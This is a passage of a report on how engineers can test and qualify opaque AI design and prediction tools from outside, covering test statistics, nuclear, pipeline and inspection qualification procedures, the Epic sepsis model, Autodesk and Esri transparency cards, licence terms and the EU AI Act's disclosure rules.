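Checking whether predictions follow expected trends can reveal errors that a single prediction would not. Thickening a wall should not weaken the casting unless the thicker metal is of lower quality. If the engineer doubles every dimension, the strength should rise no more than about fourfold, because the areas rise fourfold and the steel is no stronger. Varying the wall thickness from 20 to 80 millimetres may also show where the training data ended. Models built from decision trees, which are common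 for tabular data, give a constant prediction beyond the last example, so a curve that goes flat at 40 millimetres suggests that the vendor had no data on thicker walls. A neural network's predictions may keep changing smoothly beyond that point, with no sign that the data has ended.

Outside testing can also recover a simple decision criterion. The engineer keeps the casting the same and raises the required load in steps from 300 kN. If the green mark disappears just above 350 kN, the program apparently requires a margin of 20 per cent over the required load. The engineer would have to repeat the test on other castings, because the vendor may use a different margin for other steels or shapes.

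A blind trial on the firm's own records tests the tool under conditions close to its real use. The firm gathers records of castings that a laboratory loaded to failure, and writes down in advance what it will count as an unsafe result, such as a prediction more than 10 per cent above the measured strength. A colleague who does not know the failure loads enters the geometries and records the version of the program. The firm then compares the predictions with the measured strengths. If it wants to use the same castings in a later trial, it should not send the failure loads to the vendor, who could train the next version on them.

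### How many tests are enough

Suppose a tool gives an unsafe result in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent tests reveal none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than this bound, *n* tests without an unsafe result would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

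| Tests, none with an unsafe result | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty perfect results are therefore consistent with a tool that is unsafe in nearly one case in twenty. A single unsafe result among the sixty would raise the bound to 7.7 per cent. Testing each casting to destruction takes several weeks, so few firms could run sixty tests, and none could run 3,000. The engineer can instead run the slow simulation thousands of times at lower cost, but those tests measure only how well the surrogate copies the simulation.

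The formula assumes that the tests are independent and representative of the work to come. Sixty castings made up of twelve designs with five small variations each may amount to little more than twelve tests, for which the bound is 22 per cent. If only three of the sixty had walls as thick as those in the Florida roof, the bound for thick castings is 63 per cent. Secret training data does most harm to outside testing here, because an engineer who does not know the model's domain of applicability cannot tell which conditions need the most tests.

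Testing a tool on difficult cases reveals faults faster than testing it on typical ones, but the failure rate on difficult cases is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. A firm needs both kinds of test and should keep their results separate.

Measured values contain more information than passes and failures. Suppose twenty castings fail, on average, at 1.02 times their predicted strength, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For a sample of twenty, statistical tables give a factor of 2.396 for a limit that 95 per cent of castings will exceed, with 95 per cent confidence:

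1.02 − 2.396 × 0.08 = 0.83

At least 95 per cent of similar castings should then reach 0.83 of their predicted strength, which for a prediction of 420 kN is about 348 kN. With passes and failures alone, the engineer would need 59 tests without a failure to make the same kind of claim. Using only twenty tests relies on the ratios following a normal distribution, and so few tests provide little evidence about the rare, very weak castings for which that assumption matters most.

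### Letting the language model direct and verified tools calculate

One way to reduce testing is to keep the opaque model out of the engineering calculations. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a company's written procedure, inspects the input files and decides which tools to run. The calculations are done by conventional programs that the company has already verified. The engineer reviews the plan, can read every script and intermediate file, and signs off the result.

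They tried it at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish manufacturer of jet-engine components that employs the lead author. The task was to prepare loads for a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure after a neighbouring component had changed. The new load data differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

| Change | What it would do to a conventional script |
|---|---|
| A different file format | The script could not read the file |
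| Imperial units instead of metric | Wrong loads, with no error message |
| New names for the points where loads act | The later finite-element run would fail |
| A correction factor of 1.04 on forces in one direction | Wrong loads, with no error message |

Errors that produce no warning are the dangerous ones. If a script read a force of 1,000 pounds as 1,000 newtons, the finite-element program would correctly calculate the stresses for a load less than a quarter of the true one.

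Two engineers used the system. One approved a seven-step plan, let the model do the whole task and checked the files afterwards. The other, who had not worked with such systems before, asked for one step at a time. Both got the same output, and the model handled all four changes. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues then ran the task ten more times, and all ten runs passed their checks. They compared the loads with a reference that a company expert had checked. They also had a language model assess each script, and the expert reviewed its assessments.

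After ten passes in ten runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The runs also repeated a single scenario, so they measure consistency more than how the system copes with other inputs. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use the same arithmetic, by analogy with the strength values that aerospace engineers use for materials, and calculate that it takes 29 consecutive passes to show 90 per cent reliability and 299 to show 99 per cent. For deployment they recommend at least ten passes per case, because an engineer still reviews the output, and a new evaluation whenever the model, its instructions, the tools or the procedure changes. They also acknowledge that two engineers prove little about engineers in general, and that the results come from one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

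The separation was incomplete because some of the arithmetic was in new, unverified code. The language model wrote the script that converted the units and applied the factor of 1.04. But the script is short and readable, and an engineer can check the factor in a few seconds. The company's written procedure also omitted steps that experienced engineers knew by heart, so the researchers had to add them. The design suits work that has a documented method and trusted programs. It does not help with a failure ranking, because no verified program exists for the language model to call.

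### How the nuclear industry accepts commercial software

Some industries have turned outside testing into a qualification, a documented procedure for accepting a tool for a defined use. In American nuclear power, an engineer may want to design safety-related equipment with commercial software whose supplier has no nuclear quality programme. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) distinguishes two ways of using such software in its *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs* (2013).

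If the engineer independently verifies every output, the program itself needs no special acceptance. The check may be a hand calculation, a run of a comparable proven program, or a comparison with experimental data or technical literature. EPRI compares this to measuring every part that comes off a commercial cutting machine. If the engineer relies on the program alone, the buyer must first show that the program can be trusted, a process called dedication. Similarly, a factory that could not measure the parts would have to prove the machine.

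The buyer begins dedication by identifying the exact version and build of the program and the safety function it performs. The buyer then considers how the program could fail, for example through a wrong concept, an arithmetic error or a faulty connection with other software. The buyer uses these possible failures to derive critical characteristics, the properties that would give reasonable assurance if verified. A typical characteristic is accuracy within a stated percentage over a stated range of inputs. The buyer sets an acceptance criterion for each characteristic, verifies it by one or more of four methods, and documents the results.

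| Method | What the buyer does | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Runs test cases on the delivered program in its working environment | Information on the inputs and functions |
| Survey of the supplier | Checks the supplier's written quality controls and whether staff follow them | Procedures, test records, staff qualifications |
| Source verification | Witnesses tests during development | Access at key stages, which EPRI considers unlikely for off-the-shelf programs |
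| Performance history | Reviews how the supplier and the program have performed | A record of past use |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed the guideline in Regulatory Guide 1.231, which it announced in *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). According to *Regulatory Guide 1.231* (Jackson, 2017), a presentation to auditors of nuclear suppliers, the guide applies only to the safety-related use of commercial design and analysis programs, such as those for finite-element and seismic analysis. One of the NRC's conditions, as EPRI (2017) explained to users, is that they must read "should" as "shall" throughout the guideline. The endorsement covers dedication but not EPRI's method for deciding which programs need it.

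A buyer can complete much of this procedure without seeing the code. Where design information is missing, EPRI allows the buyer to work from the program's function, and accepts that showing accurate results across the intended range can address many possible failures at once. But EPRI also lists characteristics that depend on how the supplier developed the program, including coding practices, change control and the thoroughness of testing. The buyer normally needs the supplier's records to check these.

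EPRI wrote the guideline for conventional programs, so the buyer establishes that a program is suitable before dedication begins, partly by checking that its scientific basis agrees with published research. The casting model has no published theory to check. A nuclear buyer could still compare the model's outputs with experiments, but would need the training data to justify interpolating between those experiments. The guideline does not list training data among the things a supplier should document.

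### How pipeline operators check an inspection tool

Pipeline inspection has a procedure that relies even more on results. An inspection tool travels through the line and records, for example, how the steel distorts a magnetic field. The vendor's software, which may use a learned model, converts the signals into a list of defects with estimated depths. The operator usually knows little about this software. The American Petroleum Institute's *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (third edition, 2021), known as API 1163, describes how the operator can decide whether to believe the list.

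The vendor first provides a performance specification, which states the types of defect the tool can find, the probability of detecting them, and a sizing tolerance with its certainty. A typical specification for metal loss gives a depth error of no more than 10 per cent of the wall thickness for 80 per cent of defects. The vendor must also name the essential variables that could change the tool's performance, such as its speed or the method of analysis, and state the range over which the specification holds.

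After the run, the operator checks that the tool worked properly and stayed within those limits, then compares the results with other evidence. For a low-risk line, earlier inspections may be enough. Otherwise the operator excavates some of the reported defects, measures them and counts how many depths fall within the tolerance. A few excavations can show that the tool performed worse than its specification, and more let the operator estimate its accuracy on that run.

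Suppose the operator excavates ten defects and finds that only five of the tool's depth readings are within the tolerance. A tool that met an 80 per cent specification would do this badly about 3 per cent of the time, so the operator has good grounds for rejecting the claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because even if all ten readings were within the tolerance, the true proportion could still be as low as 74 per cent. The operator would need fourteen out of fourteen to show 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Operators also seldom dig where the tool reports little damage, so the excavations reveal few of the defects it missed unless the crew examines the pipe on either side.

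API 1163 lets the vendor keep its algorithm secret but requires it to commit to an accuracy figure that an operator can test by excavating. An equivalent for the casting program would be a promise that, for walls between 20 and 40 millimetres, the predicted strength will be within 10 per cent of the measured strength in 95 per cent of cases. The engineer would also know that the promise does not cover a 70-millimetre wall. The approach depends on the operator being able to check the figure by excavating, so it would be of little use for a prediction of remaining life.

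### How inspectors qualify machine learning

European nuclear inspectors have a procedure written specifically for machine-learning models used in non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the part. The procedure appears in Recommended Practice 13 of the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the latest edition of ENIQ's general method, adds Recommended Practice 13 to its table of recommended practices.

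The vendor must freeze the model before qualification, so that it stops learning, and give it a version number. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors cannot use its results until it is qualified as a new version.

The vendor then writes a technical justification. A conventional one relies heavily on physical reasoning. For example, an inspector can explain why a tilted crack reflects an ultrasonic beam less strongly, so a few tests on the worst cases can cover many cracks. ENIQ expects more experimental evidence for a learned model because nobody can give a comparable reason for its judgments. The justification must describe the algorithm and training data in enough detail for a reader to assess how the algorithm might fail and whether the data are sufficient. The data should cover the inspection target, include representative flaws and flaw-free material, and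 have no bias that would harm the results. The vendor also has to declare any simulated or artificially altered data and explain how it kept the training, test and qualification sets independent.

The next step is a blind trial on data that is new to the model. The qualification body, which judges the evidence, may require the model to detect every flaw at or above a target size and keep its sizing errors within limits. The body can add smaller flaws to test the model's margin. If the flaws are representative and independent, detecting 29 out of 29 would show a detection probability of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

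The blind trial also shows why ENIQ wants a description of the training data. Qualification bodies traditionally include worst-case flaws, such as those that are physically hard to detect. For a learned model, ENIQ suggests that flaw types with few examples in the training data may also count as worst cases. A qualification body can deliberately include these flaws only if it knows what the training data contain.

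ENIQ also recommends watching the false-call rate, which is how often the model reports flaws in sound material. Most of what an inspector scans is sound, so there are many more chances for false calls than for missed flaws. On unfamiliar data, a model's false calls are likely to rise first, and a user can count them without access to the model. This warning can fail if the model classifies the unfamiliar flaws as sound material.

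ENIQ concludes that qualification is necessary even when a human inspector examines all the data, because the model's marks may influence the inspector. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers marine and offshore inspection, among other industries. It leaves responsibility for the outcome with people, and lists data quality, model development and validation among the issues AI tools raise.

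### When customers tested a hospital model

In medicine, customers have tested a proprietary model after its vendor had sold it widely. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

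They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

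The study shows that outside testing can work, since it contradicted the vendor's figure without using the vendor's data. But the hospital needed tens of thousands of records with known outcomes, and a bridge owner or a designer of unusual castings will never have that many cases. The results also appeared after many other hospitals had adopted the model.

The measured accuracy also depended on when the researchers took the score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reported an area under the curve of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A model can appear accurate partly by picking up signs that doctors already suspect the disease, such as the tests they order. An asset-failure model could do the same if its inputs included emergency inspections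 ordered because a pipe was already leaking. A customer who knows the model's inputs can look for this fault directly, but one who sees only its scores has to think of testing for it.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so the figures from 2021 apply to an earlier version. The health news outlet STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it.

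### Why some auditors want access to the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access, which only lets an auditor test a model's outputs, cannot support a thorough audit. They compare it with white-box access, which lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal calculations. They also consider "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

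Their basic objection is that outside tests show only how a system behaves on the inputs someone thought to try. A casting model with ten inputs, each set to ten values, has ten billion combinations. At one test a second, trying them all would take more than 300 years. An auditor who can see inside the model can calculate its gradients, which show how the output changes with each input, and use them to search for the worst cases. Casper and colleagues add that outside tests make it hard to examine a system's parts separately or to find the cause of a fault, and that explanations produced without access to the model can mislead.

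How much this matters depends on the tool. If a model has ten numerical inputs, an engineer can estimate the gradients from outside with eleven runs, one for the original casting and one with a small change to each input. A surrogate that reads a mesh of 100,000 points, with three coordinates each, would need 300,001 runs. Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues use comes from image and language models, where people have found harmful inputs far more efficiently with internal access. Their argument is therefore strong for assistants and for defect classifiers that read images. It is weaker for a small model of tabular data, which an engineer can test at closely spaced points across the range that matters.

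The engineer in Florida would learn more from the range of wall thicknesses in the vendor's data than from the model's weights. The range would show that thick castings need testing first, while the weights would not show how castings with 70-millimetre walls behave. If the firm can afford only five tests to destruction, it should use them on thick castings.

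## What engineering software vendors disclose now

The engineer in Florida could ask the vendor how thick its castings were. Two large software companies, Autodesk and Esri, already publish transparency cards, which are short standard notices that describe an AI feature, its data and its limits. Autodesk's cards list the kind of data behind a feature but have no field for the range that data covers, so a similar card for the casting program would probably not mention wall thickness.

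### The fields on an Autodesk card

Autodesk makes design programs such as AutoCAD and Revit. Autodesk announced an updated set of cards on 15 September 2026 and made them available inside its chat assistant. The company's help pages refer users to the cards for information about model training. A guide by Autodesk defines every field, and most entries come from a fixed list:

| Field | Possible entries | What the engineer with the casting would still need |
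|---|---|---|
| Data types | Eleven categories, including geometry, drawings, text and environmental data | The range of wall thicknesses, steels and loads |
| Data sources | Customer content, licensed third-party, open source, synthetic | Whether the failure loads came from tests, simulations or a formula |
| Model provider | Autodesk, third-party, or both | The name and version of the model |
| Primary technique | Thirteen categories, including classification, predictor and graph neural network | The error on castings like this one |
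| Human oversight | Yes or no | A way to tell a wrong output from a right one |
| Known limitations | Not for safety-critical use; some actions are irreversible; results may vary based on inputs; may produce inconsistent results | The conditions in which accuracy falls |

Other fields cover personal data, security safeguards such as encryption, and whether customers can turn the feature off. The guide defines no field for error rates, test results, model version, or decision criteria such as weights and thresholds. Each card also has a short free-text description, where Autodesk could give such details.

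The categories are too broad to reveal most of the faults that secret data can hide. Autodesk defines synthetic data as data "artificially generated to support model training". A vendor that ran ten thousand careful finite-element analyses would make the same entry as one that applied the 2014 ACI formula to ten thousand hypothetical beams. "Customer content" could mean results from castings that a laboratory broke, or drawings of castings that nobody ever made.

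Most of the limitations are equally general. One is that results vary with the inputs, which is true of every useful model. The engineer could not learn from it that a 70-millimetre wall needs more caution than a 30-millimetre one.

Autodesk's update improved disclosure in some ways and weakened it in others. An earlier guide had no field for known limitations or data types, and it allowed the entry "mix" when a feature had several data sources. But it distinguished open-source models from licensed ones, which mattered because outsiders can examine an open-source model. It also showed whether customers could keep their data from being used to develop a feature, while the current choice field shows only whether they can turn the feature off.

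### Three features that affect design

The missing information matters less when the user can easily check the result. AutoConstrain, a feature of Fusion, suggests constraints and dimensions for a sketch. A constraint might keep two lines parallel or a hole at the centre of a plate. The designer can see each suggestion on the sketch and reject it, so a broad description of the training data is probably enough. Autodesk also refers users to an article by its research department on how the tool works.

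Generative Design in Revit proposes alternatives and scores them against goals and constraints that the user defines, such as more daylight or lower cost. The user therefore knows some of the decision criteria from the start. Tools of this kind may not need training data. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, varies a set of designs and keeps the best. The guide provides the entry "N/A (no model training)" for techniques that do not learn from examples. Users of these tools still need to know how the program combines the goals into a score and which designs it discards, but the cards have no field for either.

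The Submittals Evaluation Agent, a beta feature of Forma, is harder to check. A submittal is the information a contractor sends for approval about a product it plans to use. The agent compares the submittal with the project specification and lists possible problems in an advisory report. A reviewer can check each listed problem, but can find the ones the agent missed only by reading both documents in full. If a set of submittals contains 40 real discrepancies, an agent that detects 90 per cent of them misses 4, and one that detects 60 per cent misses 16. The card has no field for the detection rate, so it could be identical for both agents.

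### More specific information outside the cards

Some of Autodesk's most useful disclosures are in release notes and help pages. InfoDrainage, its drainage design program, includes a machine-learning tool that predicts where floodwater will collect. Autodesk's *InfoDrainage 2025* (2024) announced that the tool could now take account of ponds and swales (shallow channels that carry or hold rainwater), and acknowledged that earlier versions had been "blind" to those that users added. An engineer who had added a pond in an earlier version could infer that the predicted flood map did not account for it. This limit affected one of the tool's main uses, since Suesz (2026), in the Autodesk post *Is the InfoDrainage ML Deluge tool ‘the future in drainage AI?’*, presents it as a way to analyse surface flow and decide where to place stormwater controls.

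According to Autodesk's *Construction IQ FAQs*, Autodesk developed and validated Construction IQ, which identifies risks on building projects, with data from a select group of customers who had signed a pilot agreement. This is more specific than the entry "customer content" would be, but a contractor who builds hospitals would still want to know whether any of those customers built hospitals.

Autodesk gives users of Forma's rapid wind analysis a way to check the learned model, but no figure for its accuracy. Its announcement, *Forma Site Design's rapid wind analysis offers instant insights into wind conditions* (2023), introduced the model as a complement to the program's slower analysis, which it said "gives exact results for verification". "Exact" is too strong, since any wind simulation is an approximation. But an architect can run both analyses on the same site and measure the difference,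 which is more informative than an average error from sites the architect has never seen. The announcement also doesn't describe the training data.

### When the model belongs to another company

If a feature uses a model that another company trained, Autodesk can enter "N/A (third-party model)" for the data types, the data sources and personal data. The entry means that the provider trained the model independently. Autodesk may not know what the training data were, so it may be unable to answer an engineer's questions about them. The guide does not require the card to name the provider, so the engineer may not know whom else to ask.

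Autodesk says in *Trusted AI* (2026) that many of its AI features use its own models and others use third-party models. It says it evaluates the third-party models for risk and holds them to its privacy principles and security standards. Those checks protect customers' data but don't necessarily show how well a model performs on a particular engineering task. In an earlier article on construction, Autodesk called its approach to AI "native" and contrasted it with that of companies that rely on third-party services, which could compromise data security.

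Engineers can question a tool's results more easily when the vendor names its supplier. Forma can estimate embodied carbon, the greenhouse gases released in making and assembling a building's materials. Autodesk's *From Concept to Carbon* (2024) identifies the engine used for the analysis as C.Scale, from a team at the architecture firm EHDD, so an engineer who doubts a carbon figure can ask EHDD about the data and methods behind it.

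Developers of large general-purpose models are less likely to answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores these companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects the companies were most secretive about. The researchers changed some indicators, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test.

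Autodesk's Tandem Connect, which links building data from different systems, has a beta feature that lets customers connect a language model they already subscribe to. Autodesk cannot describe the training data of a model it did not select, so customers have to ask the model's developer.

### Esri's cards

Esri makes ArcGIS, a mapping program that engineers use to plan and manage pipelines, roads and power networks. Many of the AI models in ArcGIS have model cards, which describe the model itself. Esri's *Transparency card structure* explains that model cards do not show how the company has built a model into a product, how it intends the feature to be used, or how it reduces the risks. Esri created its transparency cards to add that information.

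Esri's cards cover validation, risk mitigation and known limitations, including potential biases and accuracy constraints. These topics are closer to an engineer's questions than the four standard limitations in Autodesk's guide. However, a card may discuss accuracy without giving a figure, and Esri also uses predefined answers in some sections. The data sources section covers the data that a feature processes and how Esri handles it, not the data used to train the model.

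The transparency cards apply only to generative AI, so a conventional classifier that finds cracks in aerial photographs would have at most a model card. As of November 2025, Esri had no generative features in full production and was publishing transparency cards for those in beta. If a generative feature has both kinds of card, an engineer could look for the training data in the model card and the intended use in the transparency card.

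### Tools that customers train themselves

Part of the secrecy disappears when the customer supplies the training data. Autodesk's earlier guide had a "customer trained" category for this. Two of Autodesk's current examples are in Maya, an animation program, where users can train a model of a character's movement on their own computers. One of them, the Machine Learning Deformer, keeps the customer's data and the finished model on the customer's computer.

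Engineering simulation has similar tools. In 2024 Ansys, a simulation software company, introduced SimAI, a surrogate that customers train on their own simulation results. If the Florida firm trained such a tool on its own castings, the engineer would know the thickest wall in the data and where each failure load came from. The engineer could also calculate how far the new casting is from the closest one in the training data, and keep some castings out of training to test the tool.

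Some information would remain secret, including any other data the vendor used to train the model before selling it and any default settings that determine how the program divides cases between training and testing. The firm must also do work that a vendor would otherwise do, such as making sure that near-duplicate castings do not inflate the test score.

Licences could prevent customers from training models on their own designs. The podcast *AI In Construction* reported, based on an October 2025 magazine article, that Autodesk was restricting such training, but later published a correction. Autodesk had said that the relevant clause dated from 2018, was meant to stop others from using machine learning to copy its software, and did not prevent customers from training models on their own content.

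### Why the cards are short

Autodesk modelled the cards on nutrition labels so that customers could quickly see what a feature does, how the company trained it and what its limits are. The company seems to be writing mainly for customers worried about their data. *Trusted AI* cites an Autodesk survey in which 98 per cent of leaders in its industries used at least one AI tool and 60 per cent called security their biggest concern about adopting AI.

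*Autodesk Webinar Recap* (Stewart, 2025) gives another argument for keeping the card short. Stewart works for Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, and the webinar featured Autodesk's director of trusted AI, Ousama Lakhdar-Ghazal. Lakhdar-Ghazal argued that too much technical detail tires readers without informing them. A construction safety officer and a film director care about different risks, so Autodesk uses the card as a first layer and provides more detail elsewhere. This is a sensible reason for a short card, but an engineer who needs an error rate will find it only if another layer includes it.

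Autodesk has evidence that customers like the cards. Stewart reports that 70 per cent felt the cards had answered their questions about AI, although some wanted more depth. *Trusted AI* adds that customers who had seen the cards were 3.3 times more likely to use Autodesk's AI features and 6.2 times more likely to share data to improve them. It does not give the starting level, so use could have risen from 3 to 10 per cent or from 25 to over 80.

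None of these figures measures whether the cards help anyone choose a suitable tool or reject a wrong output. Being more willing to use a feature helps customers only if the feature is accurate enough for the job.

Autodesk probably has more of the missing information than it publishes. According to *Trusted AI*, staff from several departments evaluate each new AI feature's data integrity, model performance and risks before release, and the company tests its own models for consistency and accuracy. Its AI development platform is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is evidence that Autodesk has procedures for risk and oversight, but it doesn't show how accurate any particular model is.

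### What the licence promises

In September 2026, Autodesk (2026) announced new AI features, and its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, said that for its customers "'probably right' is wrong", because their work has real-world consequences. Autodesk's *Terms Of Use*, whose general terms date from 30 March 2026, do not promise that an output is even probably right. They describe the company's products as tools that do not replace the customer's professional judgment or independent analysis and testing, including on stress and safety. They make the customer solely responsible for the results and for setting up adequate procedures to test their accuracy.

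Autodesk provides the software "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate, reliable or complete. For the first 90 days of a paid subscription, it warrants that the product has the general features described in the user documentation. If the product lacks those features, Autodesk can try to fix the problem or refund the subscription. Statements about performance made outside the terms are for information only. This probably applies to the transparency cards, so a customer could not treat a card as a guarantee.

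The terms also cap Autodesk's liability at the greater of $1,000 and what the customer paid for the product in the previous year. If a firm pays $3,000 a year and a wrong output leads to $400,000 of repairs, the cap is less than 1 per cent of the loss. The customer must cover Autodesk's losses if someone else brings a claim over the customer's use of the software or its output. The terms do not exclude liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by Autodesk's gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and some countries' laws limit such clauses further.

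There is a reasonable case for terms like these, because Autodesk sells the same program to people who design garden sheds and people who design stadiums, and cannot know what each will do with a result. The terms also apply to its conventional software, so they don't suggest that Autodesk considers its AI features especially unreliable. AEC Magazine's *AEC September / October 25* (2025) is more critical of design software licences in general, arguing that they now shift power from users to vendors.

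The card entry "Not for safety-critical use" goes further than the licence because it advises against a type of use. Autodesk's guide says nobody should rely on the feature or its outputs "to fulfill a safety function". That meaning is clear for an emergency shutdown system but less clear for a roof, which must stay up but isn't normally called a safety device. A cautious engineer would apply the entry to the casting and would not seal drawings based on the 420 kN alone. The engineer could still use the tool to compare early designs, given an independent calculation or test.

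By default, the terms allow customers to use beta and pre-release features only for non-commercial evaluation and only for 30 days, and they state that the code may not be fully tested. A feature's documentation can change these terms, so an engineer should check it before using a feature such as the Submittals Evaluation Agent on a paid project.

The licence can also make the engineer's own checks harder. It lets Autodesk modify or replace a product, and Autodesk promises only to try to notify customers of major changes. Customers may be unable to refuse some updates, even if these make their earlier tests outdated.

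The terms also forbid customers to reverse engineer the software or "otherwise attempt to discover, learn, or study" its underlying algorithms, unless the law allows it. Comparing predictions with laboratory tests seems to be the independent testing that the same terms require. But if the casting program had this clause, raising the load in steps to find the threshold for the green mark might count as studying the algorithm. The engineer would need the vendor's permission or a lawyer's opinion to be sure.

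## What the law makes vendors disclose

Autodesk and Esri publish their cards voluntarily. Several laws require vendors to disclose something about training data or decision criteria, but an engineer who uses design software gains little from them. Some laws apply to other kinds of AI, and others direct the information to a regulator, another software company or a court.

| Law | Who must disclose | Who receives the information | Value to a user of design software |
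|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendors of AI for certain listed uses | Regulators, with a shorter version for users | Little, because the list omits most design software |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of large language models and similar systems | Regulators, companies that build on the model, and the public | Mostly indirect |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | The public | A broad description of an assistant's data |
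| US HTI-1 rule | Vendors of certified health records software | Hospitals and clinicians | None, but a useful precedent |
| US independent-review test | Vendors who want to avoid regulation as a medical device | Clinicians | None, but a useful precedent |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defendants in a lawsuit | The injured person, by court order | Only after an injury or damage to private property |

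### Which questions each level of disclosure can answer

Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation, which describes training data, from access, which lets an outsider examine the data. Documentation can cover the data set itself, such as its size, sources and cleaning, or its supply chain, such as who collected and labelled the examples. The most limited form of access is a membership query, in which an outsider submits an item and learns whether the training data contain it. Fuller access means seeing part of the data or all of it. For the casting program, different levels would answer different questions:

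| The engineer's question | Least disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How thick was the thickest casting? | A description of the data set |
| Did the failure loads come from tests, simulations or a formula? | A description of the supply chain |
| Did the vendor train on the castings that the firm wants to use as a test? | A membership query |
| Do the data fairly represent the castings that firms order? | A large random sample |
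| Which training castings are most like this one? | All the data, or a search of them by the vendor |

A law can require a description of the data without requiring the first two answers, even though each would fit on one line. Shen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between a law's aim and its required disclosures the specification gap. They also describe an enforcement gap, between what companies must disclose and what anyone makes them disclose accurately, and an impact gap, between publishing information and changing what developers or users do.

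None of the current policies examined requires membership queries. These queries are also hard to design, because a search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations. A search for a casting could miss a record whose values the vendor had converted from pounds to newtons and rounded.

The levels apply only to data, not to decision criteria such as the margin behind the green mark.

### Whether design software is high-risk under the EU AI Act

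The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its most detailed disclosure duties on vendors of high-risk AI systems. It does not help the engineer in Florida, but it could help a colleague in Lyon who uses the same program for a roof there.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry covers a tool only if it belongs to a listed sector, helps run the infrastructure, and counts as a safety component. Most design software fails at least one of these conditions.

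| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Casting program for a roof | No | Roofs are not in a listed sector |
| Program for designing a new water main | Probably not | The engineer uses it before the main is in operation |
| Ranking of existing mains for replacement | Probably not, but arguable | It helps manage the network but protects it only indirectly |
| Model that monitors water pressure and warns of danger | Probably | It directly protects a working network |

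The ranking is the hardest to classify. Under the Act's definition, a component can be a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, and a bad ranking could leave a dangerous main in service. But the Act's introductory recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, such as water pressure monitoring. A ranking protects the network only indirectly, if someone later decides to replace a pipe because of it. Even if the ranking fell within Annex III, the vendor could claim an exemption for AI that only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk.

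AI can also be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or pressure vessel, that needs approval by an outside body. This could cover a model that controls a lift's brakes. It would not normally cover the program an engineer used to design the lift, because the program is not part of the lift.

Classification depends on the intended purpose that the vendor states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Autodesk warns on its cards against using a feature to fulfil a safety function, in wording that resembles the Act's definition of a safety component. Whatever Autodesk's reason, such wording strengthens a vendor's case that its product is not high-risk.

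The wording could also leave a customer worse off. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the vendor's duties, including the duty to document the training data. A water utility might do this by connecting a design tool to its valves and using it to protect the network. The original vendor must normally help with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

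### What the vendor of a high-risk system must disclose

Article 11 requires the vendor to prepare technical documentation before selling the system, and Annex IV sets out the contents. The vendor must describe the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also explain the system's general logic and main design choices, what the system optimises, and how much its parameters matter. The vendor must describe its tests and include dated, signed test reports.

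If the casting program were high-risk, this file would probably contain most of what the engineer wants to know about the data and the green mark. But the vendor prepares it for regulators and the bodies that approve products, and customers have no right to read it.

The instructions for use that customers receive under Article 13 must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the vendor measured it, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also help users interpret the output and explain how to maintain the system, including its software updates. An engineer could use all of this, but the duty to provide information about training data is weaker because it applies only "when appropriate". A vendor could decide that an accuracy figure was enough and omit the range of wall thicknesses in the training data.

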